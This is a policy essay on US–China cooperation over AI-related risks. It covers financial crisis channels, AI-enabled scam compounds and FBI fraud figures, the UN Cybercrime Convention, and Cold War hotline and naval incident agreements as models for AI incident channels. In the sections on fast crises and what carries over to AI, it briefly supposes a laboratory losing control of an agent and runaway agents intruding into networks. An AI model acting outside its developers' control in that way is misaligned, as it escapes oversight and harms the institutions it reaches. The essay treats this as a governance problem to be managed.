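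Bessent linked this work to China during the Beijing summit in May, when he said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Officials feared at the time that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets. Bessent also told CNBC that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. His case for cooperation was fairly narrow, since it covered attackers whom neither government controls and assumed that the United States would keep its lead.

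China was likely to have more reason to listen over time. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, expected Chinese models to reach comparable abilities soon, and argued that a model built in either country can do harm anywhere. But the first defensive measures were national. Anthropic gave early access to a small group of companies, such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan, and the Treasury helped American banks. Chinese banks benefited mainly indirectly, because software makers that fix a flaw usually send the update to all their customers.

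### How far China and the United States share the risk

In November 2023, criminal hackers used ransomware against the New York brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, a state-owned bank, and disrupted the settlement of some trades in US government bonds. The attack showed how closely the US and Chinese financial systems can be connected. It affected a Chinese bank and a US market, so both governments had reason to want the system running again.

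Trade and investment give the United States and China broader reasons to want stable markets. China held roughly $700 billion of US government debt in late 2025, according to official American figures, and Chinese exporters lose sales when American customers cut their spending. Investors also watch relations between the two countries. The World Economic Forum (2026) described the market reaction to the May 2026 summit as "cautious relief".

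China's losses would depend on how long the disruption lasted. If bond prices fell sharply and recovered within the hour, a long-term holder would lose almost nothing. A lasting fall of 5% would cost China about $35 billion on paper. A long failure of dollar payments could be worse, because Chinese companies would struggle to pay suppliers and collect payment from customers.

China is partly protected from a crash abroad. Its capital controls limit how much money can cross the border, so panicking investors cannot easily pull their savings out of the mainland. Foreigners hold just over 4 trillion yuan of mainland shares, only a few per cent of the market. The mainland's stock exchanges are also closed during New York trading hours, so a crash like the one in 2010 would be over before they opened. Hong Kong has no such controls and is more exposed. Capital controls also don't protect against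 software flaws, so a Shanghai bank that uses a vulnerable operating system may be as easy to break into as a New York one.

A state might also see an opportunity in a rival's market trouble. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, later wrote that Chinese officials had told him Russia had proposed that both countries sell bonds of the American mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to force Washington into an expensive rescue. Paulson wrote that China declined, while Russia denied the story. If his account is accurate, China had more reason than Russia to avoid such a sale because it had a larger financial stake in the United States. That restraint could fail in a military crisis, when a government might accept heavy financial losses to distract its opponent.

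### The US–China Financial Working Group

The United States and China have a precedent for talking about financial emergencies. In September 2023, they set up an economic working group and a financial working group. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen hoped the groups would provide "a durable channel of communication" (Fortune, 2023). The US Treasury and China's central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBOC), led the Financial Working Group.

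At the Financial Working Group's fifth meeting, in Shanghai on 15–16 August 2024, the U.S. Treasury and the PBOC exchanged letters about coordination "during times of financial stress". They also exchanged lists of people to contact about financial stress and "operational resilience issues", according to the Treasury's *Fifth Meeting of the Financial Working Group*. Such issues would seem to include a cyberattack that stops a bank from working. Officials had prepared in June and July with technical exchanges on operational resilience and on the hypothetical failure of a bank large enough to matter worldwide.

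The two governments made a modest promise. The American summary refers to "appropriate information sharing", and the Chinese one to keeping communication "timely and smooth", as translated in Stars and Stripes (2024). Neither government said which events would oblige it to call the other, or how soon. An analyst at Eurasia Group, quoted in South China Morning Post's *Senior Chinese and US finance officials agree to ‘continue to meet regularly’*, thought the US-China group could reduce misunderstandings but would not be the main place to settle disputes.

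The group probably no longer operates. It met in Washington in October 2024 and held its seventh meeting in Nanjing that December (Global Times, *China-US Financial Working Group holds 'professional, pragmatic, candid and constructive' talks*, 2024). The Biden administration left office a month later, and neither side appears to have announced an eighth meeting. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, US government bonds fell and traders speculated that China was selling its holdings in retaliation. This was an obvious occasion to use the contact list to check, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

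Senior officials still talk. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held economic talks in New York on 20 September 2026 that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). But those meetings deal mainly with trade disputes, and a vice premier is not on call to handle incidents. China has also started similar financial groups with other countries. Xinhua's *China-UK Financial Working Group holds inaugural meeting in Beijing* (2026) reported that China and Britain agreed at their group's first meeting to cooperate more on crisis management. Beijing evidently still finds the format useful, so reviving the group with the United States would need little new diplomacy.

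### What a call could add in a fast crisis

A working contact list would not have helped during the flash crash. Only 13 minutes passed between the start of the large sale and the five-second pause, and it was the middle of the night in Beijing. An American official who woke a Chinese counterpart could not have explained what was happening, and the counterpart could have done nothing about prices in New York. If AI trading makes crashes faster, the first response will have to come from circuit breakers and other automatic limits, which each country can install without its rival's agreement.

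The call becomes more useful over the next few hours. If a crash began at 2.32 pm in New York in summer, Shanghai's stock exchange would open about seven hours later. Before then, the People's Bank of China would want to know whether American payments were going through, whether the exchanges expected to reopen and whether US officials suspected an attack. A cyberattack on payment systems leaves more time for such questions, since repairs can take hours or days. The two sides could tell each other which software was affected, or arrange for a Chinese bank's New York branch to make its payments while its systems were down.

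Finance officials would still lack answers to some of the most important questions. A central banker in Beijing is unlikely to know whether a Chinese laboratory has lost control of an agent, and a Treasury official may not know what American intelligence agencies are doing. The financial contacts would therefore need a quick way to reach the people who handle AI incidents, and those people would need to reach the developers.

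Financial warnings also differ from most other warnings because the recipient could profit by trading on them. News that a large bank cannot make payments is worth a great deal to anyone who learns it before the public does, and the Chinese state owns banks and funds that could trade on it. American officials would therefore have a good reason not to warn China until they had told the public. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that the recipient will not pass such a notice to anyone who trades, but the sender would find it hard to check whether the recipient had complied.

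## AI-enabled fraud and scam compounds

A market crash caused by AI trading is still mostly hypothetical, but criminals already use AI to steal from individuals. Gangs in Southeast Asia commit many of the largest frauds, and they defraud both Americans and Chinese. The two governments have mostly pursued the gangs separately, even though fraud looks like an easy subject for cooperation because neither government is the culprit. In the largest case, they ended up arguing over the money.

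### What AI adds to a scam

Cryptocurrency investment scams, often called "pig butchering", cost Americans more than any other online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, describes how they usually work. A scammer contacts the victim by text message, social media or a dating app, moves the conversation to a messaging service and slowly wins the victim's trust. The victim then sends cryptocurrency to a fake investment platform that displays invented profits, which encourages larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees. Other scammers may later offer to recover the losses, also for a fee.

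AI chat software writes fluent messages in the victim's language, so the gang needs fewer staff who speak it. It can also start thousands of conversations, each worded differently. AI can fake a video of a celebrity recommending the investment, or clone a voice so that a caller can pose as a relative in trouble. Impersonation works on companies too. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues.

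Automation probably matters most, because it makes unlikely victims worth approaching. As a hypothetical example, suppose a successful fraud brings in $50,000. If each conversation costs the gang $50 in labour, the gang breaks even when one target in 1,000 pays. If software cuts that cost to $5, one in 10,000 is enough. The software can therefore be far less persuasive than a human scammer and still be profitable.

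### What the loss figures cover

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before. About 22,000 of the roughly one million complaints mentioned AI. The shares below are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
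| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to firms) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and "distress" | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share is probably higher than 4.3%, because someone who receives a well-written message can't tell whether software wrote it. The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. Some complaints may be wrongly counted as AI fraud, for example if the victim mentions AI only because the fake investment promised an AI trading program. The figures also can't show whether AI fraud is growing, since 2025 was the first year the FBI published them.

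The Consumer Federation of America gives a larger estimate, which tries to include unreported crimes. It puts Americans' total losses to online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate looks like the FBI's figure multiplied by a general allowance for under-reporting. It therefore adds little independent evidence about how often criminals use AI.

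Figures for Asia are rougher. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026), Interpol's 2024 regional assessment ranked online scams as the main cyber threat. China's Ministry of Public Security reported solving 294,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2024, but that figure measures police work, not victims' losses. None of these figures shows how much AI contributed.

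### The compounds and the two crackdowns

The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Many of these people answered advertisements for ordinary office jobs and were then locked in guarded compounds. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates of at least 120,000 people held in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. If AI takes over the conversations with scam targets, gangs may need fewer captives. That would spare people from forced labour, but it would also leave police with fewer conspicuous compounds to raid.

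China has relied heavily on pressuring its neighbours. Its police began large operations with authorities in northern Myanmar in 2023, and the Ministry of Public Security says these have brought back more than 50,000 Chinese suspects. In January 2026 China executed 11 members of the Ming family's criminal group, which had run scam compounds there. Thailand cut electricity to Myanmar border towns in February 2025, weeks after traffickers took a Chinese actor across the border. China then flew many of its citizens home from the area through Thailand.

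The United States has fewer ways to send police into the region and has relied more on financial measures and the courts. The Treasury has sanctioned compound operators in Myanmar and Cambodia, and in October 2025 it cut off access to American banks for Huione Group, a Cambodian company it accused of laundering scam proceeds. The Justice Department set up a Scam Center Strike Force. The FBI says Operation Level Up, its effort against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

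Scam compounds harm both the United States and China, but either government can reduce the harm to its own citizens by shifting it to the other's, without reducing the total. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in 2025 that China had cracked down selectively on compounds that robbed Chinese citizens, and that gangs had responded by turning to Americans. The commission tends to be critical of Beijing, but the incentive it describes is real. A gang that expects a death sentence for robbing people in China, but only a distant indictment for robbing people in the United States, will prefer American victims.

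### Chen Zhi and the seized bitcoin

The case of Chen Zhi gave the two governments an obvious chance to work together. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* alleges that he ran compounds across Cambodia, kept ledgers of their profits and used bribes to avoid the police. It also describes "phone farms" that used thousands of phones and millions of numbers to reach victims. According to BeInCrypto, the United States and Britain sanctioned 146 people and entities. The Justice Department also asked a court to let it keep 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion.

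Chen was still at large. The department's announcement calls him Cambodian, but the indictment (US Department of Justice, 2025) lists him as a citizen of China, Cambodia, Vanuatu, St Lucia and Cyprus. Cambodia revoked his Cambodian citizenship in late 2025, arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. The United States holds the money. China holds Chen and has no extradition treaty with the United States, according to Crypto News Australia's *Crypto Fraud Tycoon Detained*.

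The two governments also disagree about how the United States got the bitcoin. In November 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity agency suggested that American government hackers had stolen the coins in December 2020 from LuBian, a bitcoin mining operation linked to Chen, according to The Standard's *China accuses US of hacking theft in 14 billion Bitcoin seizure*. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that public transaction records fit part of this story. The coins left their earlier wallets in 2020, reportedly in a theft by an unknown hacker, and lay untouched until mid-2024. But the records don't show who the hacker was. American authorities could have taken the coins from a criminal years later, and the court filings that ICIJ reviewed don't show how the authorities obtained them.

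Several other parties dispute the seizure. Hundreds of alleged scam victims want compensation, but the Justice Department has rejected many of their claims, partly because they can't link their losses to the seized coins. Lawyers for victims of Iranian terrorism have also made a claim, saying that LuBian had ties to Iran. Chen's lawyers argue that coins dormant since 2020 cannot contain the proceeds of the 2021 and 2022 frauds described in some of the department's most specific allegations. Prince Group says Chen is innocent. ICIJ also traced a photograph, used in the indictment as evidence of the group's violence, to an unrelated 2020 article about a medical mishap.

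The case shows that the rivalry between the United States and China can affect a criminal case even when there is a third party to blame. It doesn't show that Chen is innocent or that Washington stole the bitcoin. A joint investigation would have needed American financial records, Chinese access to the suspect, and an advance agreement on how to divide the money among victims in both countries. That agreement is now much harder to reach because billions of dollars are at stake and an accusation of state hacking is on record.

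### Fraud at the Trump–Xi meetings

Fraud has had a small place in the leaders' talks, and it appears mostly in Beijing's accounts of them. Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* summarizes the May 2026 fact sheet, covering trade, rare earths and Iran, but mentions no agreement on fraud. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which reports on the September fact sheet, doesn't mention one either. According to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi used the September talks to call for joint work against the misuse and abuse of AI. That could include fraud, but the reported call doesn't mention it.

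China's foreign ministry was more specific in November, when it listed cooperation against telecom and online fraud among the subjects discussed in Shenzhen. RMF24 (2026), a Polish broadcaster, reported this before the White House had issued its own account. Discussing cooperation does not commit either side to it. To cooperate, police would need to know which cases qualify, who answers a request and how quickly.

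### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Parties must criminalize certain acts under their own law, including hacking, interference with data and online child abuse. Article 13 covers theft and fraud committed through computer systems, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages, so the treaty already covers most AI-enabled fraud.

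The duties on evidence would probably make more difference in practice. Chat logs and payment records often sit with a private company in another country, and the usual legal requests for them can take months or years. By then a gang may have moved its money and destroyed its servers. The convention lets a state ask another to preserve data quickly while the formal request goes ahead, and sets up a network of 24-hour contact points, as La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito* explains.

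The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. By early November 2026, 95 states had signed but only three had ratified, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). These were Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and all three opted out of the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. China, Cambodia and Thailand signed in Hanoi. The United States did not, and the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the treaty. Neither the United States nor Myanmar is listed as a signatory in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, whose latest entry is from 30 July 2026. With its current signatories, the convention would not connect American police with Chinese police even if it were in force.

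Human-rights groups object that the treaty covers far more than cybercrime. States can request electronic evidence about any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that imprisons its critics could therefore ask another state for a critic's messages. The broad access was deliberate. Walker and Oliveira (2024) report in *The final call* that many countries' main aim in the negotiations was to collect and share electronic evidence.

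Supporters answer that Article 6 requires states to respect human rights and that investigative powers must come with oversight and effective remedies. A state may also refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Iran called votes to remove some of the human-rights safeguards and lost every one. These protections should work fairly well when the state receiving the request wants to use them, but they offer much less to a dissident whom both governments would like to silence.

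Some governments already want to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. China would also allow advertising, technical and payment companies to be held liable if they should have known criminals were using their services. Russia's draft is broader and includes extremism and a catch-all offence for other harmful acts. The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone writes new offences. They have the better case on fraud, because stealing is already a crime, with or without AI. The Chinese proposal on false information is more worrying, since the government would presumably decide what is false.

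### Does cooperation on fraud carry over?

Fighting fraud is probably the easiest shared interest to establish between the United States and China. Both already have many victims, and either can ask for help against a gang in a third country without admitting to anything. The interest is still uneven, because gangs can switch from targeting one country's citizens to targeting the other's. The sensible first step would be a narrow agreement, such as one to freeze stolen funds and preserve records within a day of a request.

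Even years of successful police cooperation against scam compounds would show only that the two governments share information when they have little to lose. It would be little evidence of whether they would disclose what their frontier models can do. Scammers can manage with ordinary chatbots and voice-cloning tools, including open-weight models that neither government can recall. Police share evidence about a crime after it has happened, and the bank records and chat logs mainly contain information about the gang. A state that disclosed a frontier model's test results, by contrast, could lose an advantage over its rival.

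However, the rule on preserving data could carry over to AI incidents. A state that suffers an intrusion could ask the state where the agent came from to make sure the developer keeps its logs, and the two could decide later who may read them. Complying would reveal almost nothing at first. The requesting state would still have to trust that nobody had altered the logs in the meantime, unless the developer had given a tamper-evident record of them to a third party both states accepted.

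## The Moscow–Washington hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Agreements between rival armed forces are a harder test of whether rivals will share awkward information than cooperation between police pursuing the same gang, because each government blames the other when their warships nearly collide. The United States and the Soviet Union made two such agreements that outlived the Cold War. The first set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, and the second set rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft in 1972. The United States and China later copied parts of both, but China has sometimes left American calls unanswered.

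### A line between leaders

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries' leaders negotiated through channels that could take hours to carry a message. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on how his embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and could only hope that he went straight back to the telegraph office. A leader who waits half a day for a reply has to guess what the other side has done in the meantime, and in 1962 a wrong guess could have started a nuclear war.

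*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, who suggested it to American officials in 1958. Both governments were interested, but talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed why they needed it. On 20 June 1963 they signed an agreement that President Kennedy (1963) called "a limited but practical step forward".

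The hotline linked teletype machines, which send and print typed messages, in Washington and Moscow by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A radio circuit served as backup. Simon and Simon explain that the planners preferred writing because a phone call could lead to outbursts, clumsy phrases and translation errors, while a written message gave leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, so the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), available online from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required Moscow to supply Russian-language machines to Washington and Washington to supply English-language ones to Moscow.

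The two governments promised only to keep the line working and to take each message promptly to the head of government, not to send messages or answer them. Washington also saw no need to list in advance the emergencies that would justify using the line, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. The hotline therefore had no notification threshold. Two leaders could probably manage without one, since they could judge whether a crisis was serious enough. A duty officer who finds something odd in an AI agent's logs would have a harder time judging whether to report it.

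### The hotline in the 1967 war

The hotline carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The United States supported Israel, and the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria. Soviet Premier Aleksey Kosygin's message reached Washington at 7.59 am, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages over the next six days, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

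The most successful use came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. The US Navy sent aircraft to the scene, and Soviet crews nearby might have taken them for the start of an American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and why the aircraft were flying. Simon and Simon found that Kosygin first learned of the attack from this message, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, later said that it "made a big impression on the Russians", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

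Johnson gave away almost nothing by sending this message, and Soviet crews could see whether the aircraft did what he said. The same was true two days earlier, when Soviet newspapers accused American planes of fighting on Israel's side and Johnson replied over the hotline that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow asked its ships' crews, who had seen no American planes in the fighting, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the crews had reported, so American diplomats went on denying the charge.

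The hotline also caused problems. On the morning of 6 June, Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal behind the old armistice lines, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. Moscow's instructions to its own diplomats still travelled more slowly than hotline messages, and by the time Kosygin replied, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations had accepted a ceasefire without any withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's allies. Thompson thought the United States would probably have agreed to the earlier terms.

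On 10 June Kosygin threatened over the hotline that if Israel did not stop its attack on Syria, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text himself to confirm that it contained those words. Johnson answered calmly, the fighting died down within hours, and both leaders later spoke well of the line. But its speed was also a drawback that day. A Soviet intelligence officer had arranged a lunch to find out how Washington would react to a Soviet intervention, and it took place too late to affect the decision.

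Even the form of address caused trouble, as nobody had settled it in the almost four years since the line opened. American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the premier, and Johnson's first message duly began "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

### The rules of the Incidents at Sea Agreement

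The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to prevent collisions that could start a crisis, whereas the hotline helped once a crisis had begun. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes, according to a summary by FAS. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the historian David Winkler attributes the rise in incidents to the Soviet naval build-up after the Cuban crisis and the American war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets closer together. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970, and the two navies' chiefs signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972.

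The rules apply outside territorial waters. They are quite specific, as FAS and Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, show:

- Ships must remain "well clear" of each other, must not disrupt the other side's formations and should avoid manoeuvring in busy shipping lanes.
- Surveillance ships may follow the other navy's vessels but must keep a safe distance.
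- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. They also may not launch objects towards its ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with great caution. They may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

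A 1973 protocol also protects civilian ships from simulated attacks. None of these rules limits how many ships a navy may have or bans spying. They also apply regardless of a captain's intent. Pointing a gun at another ship breaks the rule even if the crew didn't mean to fire, and the other ship's crew can film it.

Captains also need to tell each other what they are about to do. The agreement relies on the International Code of Signals, to which the two navies added a table of signals in 1974. The signal IR1, for example, means "I am engaged in oceanographic operations". The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American forces, explains that crews can send these signals by flag, flashing light or radio. For radio contact, ships use the call sign "U.S. warship" or "Russian warship".

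Complaints go through the naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other's capital. The American instruction requires crews to report a possible violation promptly, without delaying the first message to collect more evidence. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, ideally with video. Washington can then raise the matter with the Russian attaché shortly after the event, and the instruction stresses that this conversation is not a diplomatic protest. Delegations from both navies review the detailed reports every year.

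### Did the agreement work, and why did it last?

Firm numbers are scarce. FAS reports that in 1985 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He was a hawk who wanted a much larger navy, so he had little reason to flatter the Soviets. But he gave no figures, and the end of the Vietnam War may explain part of the fall. According to a review of Winkler's history of the agreement, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies. That is only about seven a year, but without a matching list for the 1960s it can't show how much the agreement achieved.

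The evidence is better that the two navies kept talking when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations involving the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The yearly review was due in Moscow on 12 May, and the Pentagon considered postponing it. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, dissuaded his superiors by arguing that the review was the proper place to complain about violations and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went but declined the more lavish entertainment. Their hosts were somewhat hurt and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

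The reviews also changed behaviour. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The US Navy changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The longest delay to a review meeting during the Cold War seems to have been six months in 1985, when the US defense secretary postponed that year's meeting after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany.

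Part of the explanation is that the participants were professionals with similar problems. Naval staffs had negotiated the agreement in just two nine-day sessions, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Low publicity probably helped too. American staff stamped papers for the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", according to a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the 1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. The admiral probably would not have admitted this in public.

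Both navies had a reason to keep the agreement because they were in similar positions. The Soviet fleet operated around the world, as the UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* points out, so each side spent time following the other and being followed. The agreement also didn't limit either fleet, so neither government had to worry that keeping it would mean falling behind.

These explanations are compatible, and a single case can't show which mattered most. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang, however, argues that both governments mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. That seems right, but it is a weak criticism, because the purpose of a code of conduct is to let two rivals go on competing without ramming each other.

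### The Chinese counterparts

The United States and China have never signed a full equivalent of the 1972 agreement. They have built up something similar in pieces.

| Arrangement | What the two sides agreed | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | Yearly meetings, working groups and special meetings on safety at sea | Rules for crews, or a contact for emergencies |
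| Defence telephone link (2008) | A line between the two defence establishments | Any duty to take a call |
| Memorandum on air and sea encounters (2014, with an air-to-air annex in 2015) | Rules of behaviour, including a ban on simulated attacks | Legal force, or a review separate from the 1998 meetings |

A second memorandum in 2014 dealt with voluntary notice of major military activities.

The 1998 agreement is weaker than its name suggests. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), in "The World and Japan" Database, commits the two defence ministries to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations. Either side can end it with three months' notice, and a side that can't attend a meeting need only say so in writing. The U.S. Naval Institute's article says that many provisions of the 1972 agreement went into it, but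 these covered meetings and confidentiality. Bilateral rules on what crews should do when they met did not come until 2014, and their signals came from a code that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed earlier that year.

### Unanswered calls

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but no one took his calls in the first hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

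This silence did not breach the 1998 agreement, which provided for special meetings but not for a phone call that night. Chinese officers may have been silent because they lacked permission to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, rather than as a tactic. The annual talks continued, and the two sides held their third meeting in April 2002 and recorded "remaining differences" (Office of International Information Programs, 2002).

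The 2008 telephone link was meant to make contact easier, and it seems to have done so at least once. In late 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. Ruhl recounts that General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly used the link to tell his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling the maritime safety talks and two other sets of military talks, and suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and climate change. The military talks were unrelated to her visit, but Washington valued them, so cancelling them was a way to retaliate.

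Six months later an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere. The balloon was already in the sea when the Pentagon asked, so a call could not have prevented much. The United States also cut back contact when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. China's explanation before the shooting may matter more for AI. It had said that the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course, but the American government had been tracking the balloon for days and didn't believe this. An explanation given after the other side has found the intruder is worth much less, as the earlier example of false accident claims suggests.

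In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen the military channels. The maritime safety talks, last held by video in December 2021, resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, according to VOV World. The two militaries met again in China that November. In November 2025 they held another working group meeting and annual session in Hawaii, as CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025) reported.

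### Two explanations for the silence

Beijing does not want American ships and planes to patrol near its coast at all. It argues that its rights in the 200-mile zone off its shores go beyond fishing and minerals, while Washington treats most of that zone as open to any navy. Beijing therefore sees a rule that makes patrols safer as permission for more of them. According to a study from the US National Defense University, China harasses American surveillance missions to raise their costs and risks, hoping that Washington will change its behaviour.

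This can be a rational reason to refuse a safety rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States plans 100 patrols a year and each does Beijing 1 unit of harm. Fear of a collision leads Washington to cancel 20 of them, which spares Beijing 20 units. If there is a 2% chance of a collision that would do Beijing 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 units. A rule that removed both the danger and the fear would therefore leave Beijing 10 units worse off. If a collision would do 2,000 units of harm, the expected harm rises to 40 units and Beijing should accept the rule.

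American officials usually say instead that Beijing withholds contact to get something else. The U.S. Naval Institute's article notes that China's central government has repeatedly told its defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan. If Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does, Beijing can demand something in return for holding them.

The leverage explanation fits the August 2022 suspension better, because American patrols had not suddenly changed and China also suspended work on drugs and climate. But the dispute over patrols helps explain why Beijing gives up the maritime talks so easily. It also explains why the 1972 model doesn't fully suit relations with China. Soviet ships watched the American coast, so Moscow wanted protection for its own patrols. Chinese ships have begun to travel further, including a naval group that sailed around Australia in early 2025.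 If this continues, Beijing may come to see more value in the rules.

The U.S. Naval Institute's article suggests raising the Chinese arrangements from agreements between defence ministries to an agreement between governments, like the one signed in 1972. This might make them a little harder to suspend, but it probably wouldn't stop Beijing from doing so, because the government that would sign the agreement is the one that cut off the talks in 2022.

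### What carries over to AI

The dispute over patrols should matter less for AI accidents. Washington doesn't claim a right to let runaway AI agents into Chinese hospitals, so a promise to warn about them wouldn't legitimize anything Beijing opposes. That would change if a code also covered deliberate hacking, since both states spy on each other's networks and want to continue. The leverage problem would be just as serious, because if one government values an AI incident channel more, the other can close it over Taiwan or tariffs. Some proposals for AI talks copy the 1998 agreement's format and would inherit the clause that lets either side stay away by sending a letter.

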